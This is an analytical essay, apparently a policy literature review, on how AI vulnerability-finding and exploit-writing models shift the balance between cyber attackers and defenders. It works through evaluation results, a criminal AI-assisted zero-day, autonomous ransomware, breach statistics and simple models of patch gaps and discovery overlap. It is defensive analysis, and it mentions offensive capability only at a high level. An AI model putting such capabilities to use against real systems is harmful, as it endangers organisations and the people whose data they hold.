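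Each of these steps gives defenders a chance to notice the attacker, so one mistake can be enough to defeat attackers as well as defenders. If an intrusion takes ten steps and defenders have a 20% chance of detecting each one, only about 11% of intrusions will finish undetected.

The available tests are weak evidence of how well models would do against people trying to stop them. In AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which Mosk notes had no active defenders, Mythos Preview completed every step in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

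Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some support to the view that detection will remain a problem for attackers. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges that involved breaking into current software and hardware, without planting any flaws. Astra solved 86 of them, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In separate tests of evading detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time, barely more than Sol's 51%.

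Irregular also found that Astra could not compromise fully hardened targets. In OpenAI's own expert-led tests, however, Astra escaped the sandbox of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. The results may differ because experts led OpenAI's tests or because the targets differed. Either way, a skilled attacker with such a model is more dangerous than the automated tests suggest.

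Detection also protects a particular company better than it protects companies in general. An attacker who succeeds 11% of the time has about a 90% chance of getting into at least one of 20 similar companies. An alarm helps only if somebody responds before the attacker has finished, which is harder when software carries out the attack faster than a person could.

Access to the best models is another obstacle for attackers. The companies had removed their usual safeguards for the ExploitGym tests. When the researchers restored OpenAI's filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward any exploit. This protection lasts only until open-weight models catch up. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models like Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months, and GLM-5.3 was released in September.

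### Targets that weren't worth an expert's time

An AI agent can help attackers without matching the best human hackers. Security experts Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron made this point in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security in October 2025. They argue that an agent needs to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope and sophistication, though they expect agents to excel eventually in all four. A mediocre agent that can attack thousands of organizations at once may do more damage than an expert who attacks one. The three experts think the most skilled hackers will keep an edge for now and that average criminals will gain the most.

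Scale matters because attackers, Guo and colleagues assume, strike only when they expect to earn more than they spend. For example, a dental practice that would pay a $10,000 ransom is safe from an expert whose time costs $20,000 and who succeeds one time in four, because the expert can expect to earn only $2,500. An AI agent that costs $200 and succeeds one time in ten can expect to earn $1,000. Although the agent is less likely to succeed, its attack has an expected profit of $800, and there are many similar targets.

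Until now, obscurity has also protected software that only a few organizations use, such as a booking system written for one chain of clinics, because nobody had much reason to spend weeks studying it. Defenders of such software lack one of their usual main advantages, since a fix protects only the few organizations that use it. Happe and colleagues compare AI agents with Metasploit, a tool that gave less skilled users ready-made exploits. Metasploit contains a fixed collection of exploits, whereas an agent can look for a way into a system that nobody has studied before, and the person running it needs little training.

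It is hard to measure how much attackers could earn this way. The best figures come from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, where an attacker who exploits a flaw can often take the money directly. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2026. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The amount Anthropic's models could take had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. Smart contracts are an unusually favorable case for attackers, who don't have to sell stolen data or persuade a victim to pay.

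Small organizations were never as safe as the dental practice in the example. Criminals already attack them in bulk with stolen passwords and deceptive emails, and may have little need to find new software flaws. Small organizations can also use AI for defense. Happe and colleagues expect AI agents to make security testing affordable for many that can't pay for it today. Other small organizations rely on large cloud companies, which have more computing power and expertise than most attackers.

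Even a cheap test is useful only if somebody can act on the results. Guo and colleagues expect organizations with few resources to benefit little at first, because fixing systems and installing the fixes will still take a lot of work. A dental practice with no technical staff often can't meet Schneier's condition that defenders patch quickly. Schneier, Adkins and Evron imagine that agents may one day find and patch flaws inside an organization's network without waiting for the software's maker, but they call this speculation.

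### A criminal zero-day, May 2026

In May 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. According to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*, the exploit belonged to a criminal group with a record of attacking many victims at once. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The tool's developers had written an exception into the login code that trusted something it shouldn't have. Fuzzers miss logic errors like this one, but a careful reader of the code could see that the exception contradicted the purpose of the check.

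Google had high confidence that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw, though it didn't think the model was its own Gemini. The script had tutorial-like explanations and textbook formatting, and it gave the flaw a severity score that a model had apparently made up. These clues are better evidence that a model wrote the script than that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then had a model write the code. Models are good at finding this kind of flaw, but people find such flaws too.

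Google discovered the flaw before the criminals could carry out their planned mass attack, and worked with the tool's maker to fix it. The Next Web reports that Google's Big Sleep agent made the discovery. If so, a defender's model and a criminal's model probably found the same flaw, and the defender's found it in time, which is the outcome Holley hopes for. But the public knows about this exploit because a defender caught it, and would be less likely to hear about one that no defender had found.

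State-backed groups were using models for similar work. The Next Web describes a North Korean group that sent thousands of prompts to analyze known flaws and check exploits for them. A group linked to China used Gemini to look for flaws in firmware from TP-Link, which makes home routers.

Happe and colleagues cite two attacks from July 2026. One, known as JadePuffer, was the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself. In the other, somebody used an open-source agent to break into Thailand's finance ministry. Running an attack doesn't require a new flaw, so these cases are better evidence about the steps after the exploit than about discovery. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, using at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems, according to Epoch AI. This is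 stronger evidence that models can find new flaws and use them against real systems than the criminal exploit is, although few criminals could run as many agents as OpenAI did.

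## The views in between: a costly transition, uneven benefits, or little change

Several writers accept much of both cases but not their conclusions. Some expect a damaging transition in which attackers gain for a few years and defenders gain after that. Others think the outcome depends on the defender, because a browser maker will fare very differently from a small hospital. Better flaw-finding may also change little for most attackers, who have never needed previously unknown flaws.

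### Why attackers might gain first

The idea of a transition is older than today's models. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. In their model, an attacker gets a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. Everyone who wants the flaw fixed counts as one defender. The expected number of zero-days is

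A × (N − D) / N

where N is the number of flaws in the software, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defender finds. The model assumes that the two sides search independently, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that doubling the effort doubles the finds until none are left.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides make the same effort:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Attacker's expected zero-days |
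|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When the attacker and defender each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. As both find more, the defender already knows about a larger share of the attacker's finds. The number of flaws the attacker can use still grows until each side finds half of all flaws, then shrinks because the defender misses so few.

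The cost of getting one zero-day follows the same pattern. A defender who has found 10 of the 100 flaws has spent nine times what an attacker must spend to expect one zero-day. That ratio rises to 25 at 50 flaws, then falls to nine at 90 and about one at 99. Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar pattern in ground invasions, where a wall along a whole border is worth much more than twice a wall along half of it, because an invader can go around the shorter wall.

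The model contradicts Holley on timing, because cheaper searching can worsen security before improving it. In the model, the argument that an attacker needs only one flaw is also strong while defenders miss most flaws, but fails once they miss almost none.

The results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If they use similar tools, their finds will overlap more than chance would predict. In the second row of the table, chance gives an overlap of 25 flaws. If the real overlap were 40, the attacker would have 10 zero-days instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous because greater overlap could cancel the attackers' early gain. The second assumption is that nobody adds flaws. Programmers add them to real software all the time, so defenders win in the long run only if they find most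 flaws faster than new ones appear.

### A rough 2026 and 2027

In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Timothée Chauvin, who co-wrote Epoch AI's assessment of Mythos Preview, applies similar reasoning to the current models. Chauvin argues that both sides used to be near the top of the table. Skilled labor was scarce and the amount of code was huge, so each side examined only a small part of it, and rarely the same part. Fuzzing did little to change this, because it takes work to set up and has barely been used on many important programs. Attackers could also target parts of a program they knew nobody had fuzzed.

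A model needs much less preparation, so defenders can now search most of the code that matters. Chauvin thinks Mythos Preview has already found most of the severe flaws in the programs it reviewed, and expects discovery to favor defense in the long run, especially once developers routinely check code before release.

Chauvin expects a rough transition because many machines won't get the published fixes for a long time (the patch gap). The 2019 model doesn't require one. If both sides jumped straight from finding 10 flaws to finding 90, attackers would have nine zero-days before and nine after, and would skip the levels in between, where they would have more.

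With the same figures, attackers can use nine flaws on a fully updated machine both before and after the jump. On a machine with no updates, they can also use every flaw that defenders have found and published, which brings the total to 19 before the jump and 99 after it. All 100 flaws were there from the start, but attackers learned about most of the ones they hadn't found themselves because defenders published them.

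Chauvin expects exploit-writing to strongly favor attackers, except when it is used to check reports and rank fixes. In 2025 CISA added about 240 vulnerabilities to its known-exploited catalog, while about 4,000 new ones received a "critical" rating. Chauvin attributes most of this gap to attackers' lack of time and expects it to disappear. The comparison is rough, because the catalog misses attacks that nobody noticed and includes flaws with lower ratings. Attackers may also have ignored most of the 4,000 because they had easier ways to break in. If so, saving them time would not close the gap.

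Chauvin's forecast is worse for live intrusion, the work of moving through a victim's network. Better exploit-writing will matter less as flaws become scarce, but an intruder with a stolen password doesn't need a flaw. Chauvin imagines malware that works as patiently and competently as a human operator, adapting to each machine and writing tailored messages to everyone in the victim's address book. He guesses that this could raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more, and leaves a proper look at defenses for later.

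This forecast is compatible with much of what Guo et al. and Happe et al. predict, but Chauvin separates skills that they mostly treat together. Someone who accepts the forecast could welcome every improvement in finding flaws and still fear the next model, because it will also be better at intrusion.

Francis deSouza (2026), Google Cloud's chief operating officer, gave a similar warning on April 16, 2026, nine days after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, he wrote that developers will eventually build AI models that find vulnerabilities into their work and produce code that is harder to exploit than ever. Until then, he wrote, there is a "critical window of risk" in which attackers use AI to find and exploit flaws that defenders haven't yet removed.

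DeSouza expects groups that once saved zero-days for special targets to use them for mass attacks and extortion. DeSouza thinks the time between disclosure and attack has already largely vanished, so the new problem is how many exploits an organization will face at once. Google sells many of the products that deSouza recommends, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. But some of the advice, such as dividing a network so that a break-in through one device exposes little else, doesn't require buying anything. DeSouza doesn't say when the window will close, so Chauvin's forecast for 2026 and 2027 is easier to check.

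### Defenders who don't keep up

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's table, the defender always matches the attacker's effort. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that many organizations don't. If the attacker goes from finding 10 flaws to 90 while the defender still finds 10, the attacker's zero-days rise from 9 to 81, and defenders never reach the later stage in which they gain.

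Murphy and Stone distinguish "leading-edge" organizations, such as the largest technology companies, from "trailing-edge" ones, which have old software and few security staff. A British government survey they cite found that only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. This neglect may have been a reasonable risk, because vulnerable companies far outnumbered trained attackers and most could expect to avoid attack. A company also rarely pays for the harm to customers whose data it loses. Companies tend to raise their security spending sharply after an attack, which suggests that many will respond to AI only after it has harmed them.

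The objection is strongest for software that an organization writes or configures itself. With shared software such as Linux, a company that installs the updates benefits from other people's searches for vulnerabilities. Murphy and Stone accept that customers get some protection this way, for example through Apple's devices or Google's cloud, but point out that these customers often have enough software of their own to need their own defenses.

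Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, concluded that there was no single answer to whether AI favors attackers or defenders. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected nine standard arguments that cyberspace favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and found that AI would strengthen some and weaken others.

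The question is hard to settle partly because "advantage" can refer to cost, damage or the power to threaten. If attacks became easy enough, for instance, the operator of an essential service might shut it down because nobody could protect it. The threat of attack would then have caused great harm that would not be included in a count of breaches.

Lohn thinks AI may do more to secure the code of small organizations than that of major software makers, which already employ skilled teams. Much of the work that small organizations neglect is long but not very difficult. The main US government guide to securing information systems has almost 500 pages, and a reliable model could carry out much of what it prescribes.

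Lohn disagrees with Murphy and Stone about what small organizations lack. A cheap model can fill the gap if they lack skilled people, but it will go unused if their managers don't believe an attack is likely. Many companies probably have both problems, in which case a cloud provider or software supplier that turns the protection on by default may do more good than a better model.

Lohn called these judgments preliminary and made them a year before Mythos Preview. By December 2025, Lohn sounded more worried. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes an article in which Lohn warned that layered defense itself may fail against attackers who can adapt and work on a large scale. Firefox's frozen prototypes are one counterexample, since they stopped Mythos Preview every time, but few organizations have layered defenses that effective.

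### Choices that could shift the balance

If defenders can fare so differently, policy may be able to change the result. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Withers (2025) argues that neither side's advantage is "predetermined". Withers thinks AI had on balance helped defenders up to 2025, mainly by letting them monitor large networks and respond quickly. Three factors could reverse this: the rising cost of running the best models, the automation of whole attacks, and attackers' greater tolerance for unreliable tools, a point Guo and colleagues also make.

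The point about cost challenges Holley's arithmetic. If thoroughly searching each part of the hypothetical 100-part program cost $10,000 in computing instead of $100, the attacker would pay $50,000 and the defender $1 million. Mozilla might find the money, but a volunteer project could not. Attackers could again afford to search a few parts thoroughly, while defenders could not afford to search the whole program that way.

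The evidence on cost is mixed. Withers notes that the price of any given level of AI performance had fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, but also that the best models do better the longer they run. Consistent with the second point, Mythos Preview was still succeeding on ExploitGym after two hours. Repeating this year's search will be much cheaper next year, but by then attackers may have a model that finds more vulnerabilities.

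Automating whole attacks would matter most to governments. A sophisticated operation can take months to prepare, which makes it hard to time. Withers thinks this helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI cut the preparation to days, a government could choose its targets during a war instead of breaking into them years ahead and hoping they would still be useful.

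Withers lists releasing powerful models in stages among the choices that could help defenders, and Anthropic did this seven months later with Project Glasswing. How well it works depends partly on whether a stronger model finds every flaw that a weaker one finds. If it does, an attacker with the weaker model will find nothing new in code that defenders have already searched with the stronger one. But less skilled human researchers sometimes spot flaws that experts missed. If the same is true of models, early access protects defenders less than it seems to.

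Withers also wants public money for research that helps defenders in particular, such as automatic translation of old code into languages that prevent memory errors, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has certain properties. An attacker can't use a proof that a program is safe, and Lohn observes that rewriting code to remove vulnerabilities "is not an offensive act".

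### Ways in that need no new flaw

Records of break-ins give some reason to doubt that attackers badly want new flaws, an assumption shared by Holley and those who expect attackers to gain.

In Verizon's yearly Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) for 2026, 31% of breaches started with an exploited vulnerability, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). The share had been 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Stolen credentials fell to 13%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). The breaches happened between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

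Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, found almost the same share for exploits in its 2025 cases, 32%, according to Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). Voice phishing, in which the attacker deceives somebody over the phone, came second. The shares were very different for break-ins to cloud services, SecurityWeek reported.

| Data | Exploited flaws | Other ways in |
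|---|---|---|
| Verizon, breaches from November 2024 to October 2025 | 31% | Stolen credentials 13% |
| Mandiant, all cases in 2025 | 32% | Voice phishing 11%, email phishing 6% |
| Mandiant, cloud cases | 6% | Voice phishing 23%, compromise of a third party 17%, stolen credentials 16%, email phishing 15%, insiders 14% |

About two thirds of break-ins did not begin with a software flaw. The remaining third includes old flaws with available fixes as well as zero-days, so undiscovered flaws account for less than a third of break-ins. Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploitation more on organizations falling behind with patches than on AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) comes close to stating the little-change view. Mandiant did not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches, and it traced the vast majority of successful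 intrusions to "human and systemic failures".

If most attackers were never held back by a lack of undiscovered flaws, eliminating every zero-day would barely hinder a criminal who phones a help desk and talks an employee into resetting a password. A thousand new zero-days would not help that criminal much either.

But the figures alone are not enough to support this view. They describe what attackers did when a new exploit required an expert, and attackers may choose a different way in once exploits are easier to produce. Both datasets end before Mythos Preview. They also count every breach equally, although zero-days matter most against well-defended targets. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, which Garfinkel and Dafoe mention, used four zero-days in Windows, and a stolen password probably would not have worked in their place. The trend also counts against this view,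 since exploited flaws have just become the most common way in by Verizon's count.

Even if new flaws make little difference to most attackers, AI may still help them a great deal. Murphy and Stone agree that vulnerable targets were never scarce. They conclude that the cost of human labor and of developing exploits limited the number of attacks, so they expect a surge once AI does that work. Withers reported in 2025 that most experts thought attackers had so far gained most from using AI to deceive people. The view that AI will change little is therefore most plausible when it is only about discovering flaws.

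### The facts in dispute

Most of these disagreements come down to questions that evidence could answer:

- How many serious flaws does a program contain, and can defenders remove them faster than people and models add new ones? Holley and Chauvin both need the supply to run low. Withers expects more powerful tools to keep finding flaws in complex software.
- How often do attackers and defenders find the same flaws, and do stronger models find everything that weaker ones do?
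- Can maintainers check and repair flaws as quickly as models report them?
- How long do fixes take to reach the machines in use, and how many machines never get them? The length of Chauvin's rough transition depends mostly on this.
- What were attackers short of before 2026: unknown flaws, working exploits, or people to carry out the attacks? If it was people, better discovery alone should have little effect on the number of break-ins.
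- Will a thorough search stay cheap enough for small organizations and volunteer projects, and will they act on what it finds?

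## Whether finding flaws leaves attackers fewer to use

Holley and Chauvin expect defenders to win in the end because they expect serious flaws to run low. Security researchers were arguing about whether that would happen long before AI could find flaws. In *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, the security expert Dan Geer (2014) took up a question Bruce Schneier had asked a few months earlier, whether flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing one flaw takes away a sixth of an attacker's options if a program has six, but makes no noticeable difference if it has 6,000.

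Geer believed that flaws were scarce enough to run out, and proposed that the US government buy them all. It would pay ten times any competing bid and publish everything it bought. The high prices would draw more people into looking for flaws, and publication would make other countries' stockpiles worthless. Geer admitted that if flaws were plentiful, the plan would only raise costs for taxpayers and software makers.

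The value of fixing flaws depends on how often attackers and defenders find the same ones, as well as on how many there are. A reader commenting on Schneier's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015) pointed out that if both sides always find the same flaws, fixing them is worthwhile even in a program with thousands.

The overlap between two searches also helps to estimate how many flaws there are. Schneier's post linked to a column in which Geer suggested having three or more independent teams test the same software. Biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond in a similar way. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked frogs are in the next catch. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, including 12 of the first team's 40. The second team has found 30% of the first team's flaws, so if it has also found 30% of all flaws, there are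 100 in total. The true number is probably higher, because some flaws are easier to find and both teams will tend to find those. The estimate also leaves out any flaws that neither team's methods could detect.

### Do reports decline as software ages?

In 2004 Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether all the work of finding and fixing flaws was reducing the number of break-ins. Someone who finds a flaw can report it or keep quiet. A report leads to a fix, but also to attacks on machines that don't have it. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, perhaps nobody else will ever find the flaw, and it will do no harm. But if attackers do find it, they will first use it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, and once somebody notices, the public attacks will follow anyway. Reporting therefore reduces the expected harm only if

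p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

where p is the chance that attackers would find the flaw themselves. If the secret attacks cost half as much as the public ones, p has to be more than two thirds.

To estimate p, Rescorla looked for signs that flaws were running out. If they were, people should report fewer flaws in a release as it ages. Rescorla used ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, to examine four releases: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically significant decline. Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

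Rescorla got a decline by pooling all 1,391 usable records. This method exaggerates it, because the records covered only a few years and newer programs couldn't yet have old flaws. Even so, the fitted curve implies that it takes about 2.8 years to find half of the flaws. (The paper itself gives 2.5 years in one place and about three and a half in another.)

Rescorla doubted that reporting flaws was worthwhile even at that rate, because most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now. If they discount future harm by 3% a year, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if it would do 12% more damage when attackers find it first than when someone reports it. If they discount by 12% a year, it would have to do 52% more. Rescorla thought even 12% more damage was unlikely, since somebody usually notices secret attacks fairly quickly, while many machines stay unpatched for a long time.

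These results are weak evidence that flaws don't run out. The four releases had between 39 and 111 recorded flaws each, so a real decline could easily have gone unnoticed. Rescorla also had no measure of how hard people were looking, and if more people search each year, reports can stay level even as fewer flaws remain. Rescorla recommended moving some effort from finding flaws to patching and recovery, but made an exception for research into finding flaws automatically.

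Two years later, Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* with better data on one system. ICAT often listed only recent versions of a program as affected, which made old flaws look new. Ozment and Schechter instead read through old versions of OpenBSD, a free operating system, to find when each flaw had entered the code. People had reported 140 flaws between May 1998 and November 2005, and 87 of them had been there from the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline.

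Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models of how defects run out, and one fitted well. By its estimate, people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42. The search was slow, taking at least 2.6 years to find half of the reported flaws.

Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly because its developers had long made security a priority. If even OpenBSD showed no improvement, other systems probably wouldn't. Their result shows that flaws can become scarcer in carefully maintained software, but not that they usually do. They also couldn't measure how much effort people put into looking for flaws, so some of the decline in flaws found may have come from people losing interest in old code. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number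 of fixes, so fix counts may partly reflect how many people are working on them.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added Firefox from 2011. They concluded that both had become less vulnerable over time. Pesoli and colleagues note that in 2026 Mythos Preview found old flaws in OpenBSD and 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox.

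So the falling number of reports had shown that people and fuzzers were running out of flaws they could find, though it was weak evidence of how many remained. The decline still mattered for security, because attackers used much the same methods and were presumably finding fewer flaws too. But a new generation of tools can find many flaws in a program where the previous generation found almost none.

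### How often two people find the same flaw

Before AI, the evidence on how often separate searchers find the same flaw came from people and fuzzers. In an early estimate from 2005, Andy Ozment found that Microsoft's security bulletins had credited more than one discoverer for just under 8% of flaws.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, examined 207 exploits that a private group had developed between 2002 and 2016, along with the flaws they used. Because the group kept its finds secret, Ablon could see how long others took to find and publish the same flaws. For a given period length, Ablon calculated the share of the group's secret flaws that became public in each period, removing those flaws before moving on to the next. The median share was 0.87% for 90-day periods and 5.7% for one-year periods. Over all 14 years, 40% of the flaws became public.

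Flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years and another quarter more than 9.5. If the risk of disclosure were the same every year, an average of 6.9 years would mean that about 13% of flaws become public each year, more than twice Ablon's median of 5.7%. The difference may arise partly because a median gives no extra weight to years in which many flaws became public at once.

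In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected public records of more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how many had reports from at least two different parties.

| Study | Flaws | What counted as overlap | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment, 2005 | Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004 | Microsoft credited more than one discoverer | Just under 8% |
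| Ablon | 207 exploits from a private group, 2002–2016 | Others found and published the flaw | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.7% in a year, 40% in 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | Over 2,600 flaws in four products | Two parties reported the flaw | 12.7% overall: Chrome 10.8%, Firefox 14%, Android 21.9% |

Herr and colleagues corrected their figures after publishing a first version in July 2017. The blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) examined the data behind that first version and found that the Chrome duplicates seemed to come from fuzzers. In most cases, the same fuzzer had hit the same bug repeatedly in slightly different ways. Most of the Android duplicates came from flaws in a single media library, and fuzzers had found those flaws too.

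Herr and colleagues admitted in Lawfare's *What You See Is What You Get* that they had relied on the Chrome database's own duplicate labels. They checked the records by hand and removed duplicates that Google's fuzzing system had generated or one person had reported twice. This lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. They also dropped the July version's calculation suggesting that up to a third of the zero-days seen in use each year might be flaws the US government already knew about and had kept secret.

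In the revised data, Google's fuzzing system still counts as one of the two finders when a person found the same flaw. Herr and colleagues defended this on the grounds that Google uses fuzzing to find flaws before attackers do. CyberSecPolitics criticized the inclusion of fuzzers as a defect in the data, since fuzzers naturally find the same flaws. That overlap is now relevant because attackers and defenders who use similar AI models may also find the same flaws.

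Ablon's study measured how often flaws became public, but governments that keep flaws secret mostly worry that a rival will find them and keep them secret too. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that this risk could be lower than Ablon's figures, because American agencies and their rivals may search very different software. The study also didn't cover attackers who steal exploits instead of finding the flaws themselves. Herr and colleagues mention one small piece of evidence on secret finds. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency that used five serious flaws, and someone else had already found one of them, though nobody knows whether the five were typical.

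The gap between 5.7% and 12.7% comes partly from what each study could observe. Ablon's private group kept only flaws that were useful to it, which may have been harder to find than the average Chrome bug. Herr and colleagues could see few duplicates after a fix came out, because people rarely report a flaw that is already gone. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. If nobody had fixed those flaws, more people would have found them, as happened with the flaws in Ablon's study.

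Overlap was low in all three studies. Before AI, when a defender fixed a flaw, attackers usually had not found it and probably wouldn't have found it that year. Ablon suggests this was because flaws are dense or because they are hard to find. Either would have favored agencies that wanted to keep the flaws they found secret. Better models make flaws easier to find, so overlap is probably higher now than in these studies.

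### A model of one machine

The effect of fixing flaws depends on how many flaws exist, how often attackers and defenders find the same ones, and how many fixes reach the machines in use. The following model combines these factors for a single machine, using invented numbers.

Usable flaws = N × [a(1 − d) + d(1 − i)e]

N is the number of flaws in the machine's software. Attackers find and can exploit a share a of them, and defenders find and fix a share d. The chance that the machine has installed a given fix is i, and e is the chance that attackers can exploit a flaw once its fix is public. The first term, a(1 − d), covers zero-days, and the second covers n-days. The model assumes for now that the two sides search independently.

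With 1,000 flaws, five situations give these results:

| Situation | a | d | i | e | Zero-days | N-days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides find little | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 19.6 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Both sides find half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Both find nearly all, slow updates | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 47.5 | 180.5 | 228 |
| Both find nearly all, fast updates | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 47.5 | 9 | about 57 |
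| Defenders have a head start | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 19 | 20 |

When both sides find few flaws, attackers have about 20 they can use, nearly all of them zero-days, and defenders have found too few to change that total much. When both sides find half of the flaws, the total rises to 300, because attackers have found 25 times as many and defenders have missed half of those. This is the bad middle stage that Garfinkel and Dafoe described.

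When both sides find 95% of the flaws, zero-days fall to about 48, but the total number of flaws attackers can use on the machine is 228, up from 20 at the start. The total is higher because the machine lacks a fifth of the fixes and attackers can now exploit almost any flaw they read about. Installing 99% of the fixes instead of 80% would cut the total to about 57. That is still nearly three times the starting number, so on this machine defenders would have to find more than 95% of the flaws to get back to where they started.

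With the head start, defenders find 95% of the flaws while attackers still find only 2%, yet the total is 20, the same as when defenders had found almost nothing. The fixes have replaced nearly all the zero-days with n-days.

The reason is that a fix has two effects on this machine. It takes away a flaw that attackers would have had with probability a, and it gives them one that they can use with probability (1 − i)e. Another fix therefore helps the machine only if

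a > (1 − i)e

In the head-start case both sides of this inequality equal 0.02, so the total stays at 20 however many flaws the defenders find. The same head start leaves a machine that installs 99% of the fixes with only two usable flaws. A machine that never updates is better off if the fixes are never released, as long as attackers are more likely to exploit a published flaw than to find it themselves.

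The condition resembles Rescorla's, since both compare the chance that attackers would have found a flaw with the harm of publishing it. Rescorla was pessimistic largely because attackers seemed unlikely to find any particular flaw. Better models weaken that argument by raising a. When attackers are as good at finding flaws as at exploiting published ones, so that a equals e, another fix helps any machine that installs at least some of its updates. The defenders' work therefore reduces the total in the second, third and fourth rows of the table, even though those totals are high.

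The dangerous period is when e, the share of published flaws attackers can exploit, rises before a, the share of flaws they find on their own. If attackers in the head-start case learn to exploit 95% of published flaws but still find only 2% on their own, the number of flaws they can use rises from 20 to about 182. So an early lead for defenders can leave a slow-updating machine in more danger than before if attackers get a model that is good at writing exploits but no better way to find flaws.

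### If both sides use similar models

The independence assumption matters most in the middle of the table. If both sides use the same model in the same way and find the same half of the flaws, attackers have no zero-days, and the total falls from 300 to 50. If attackers manage to search only where defenders don't and find the other half, they have 500 zero-days, and the total rises to 550. When both sides find 95%, the assumption makes little difference because defenders miss so few flaws that zero-days can only vary between 0 and 50.

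Chauvin expects attackers and defenders to find mostly the same flaws when they review the same code with the same model, which would help defenders through the worst of the transition. But attackers could try to avoid the overlap, as they did with fuzzing. They could use a different model, tell it to look for unusual kinds of flaws, or give it a program that no defender has scanned.

In May, Google caught a criminal zero-day that may be an example of attackers and defenders finding the same flaw. Such overlap is probably less common than it looks, because the public mostly hears about zero-days that a defender has found.

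The model doesn't account for some flaws being much easier to find than others. If both sides find the easy ones first, their findings will overlap more than chance predicts, even if they use different AI models. The model also counts all flaws equally. Cutting the number of usable flaws from 300 to 57 may do little to protect a machine that an attacker can take over with one flaw, but more to protect something like a browser, where an attacker needs several.

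### Scanning Firefox again

Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods such as fuzzing, probably found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the programs it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in those programs as Mythos Preview did.

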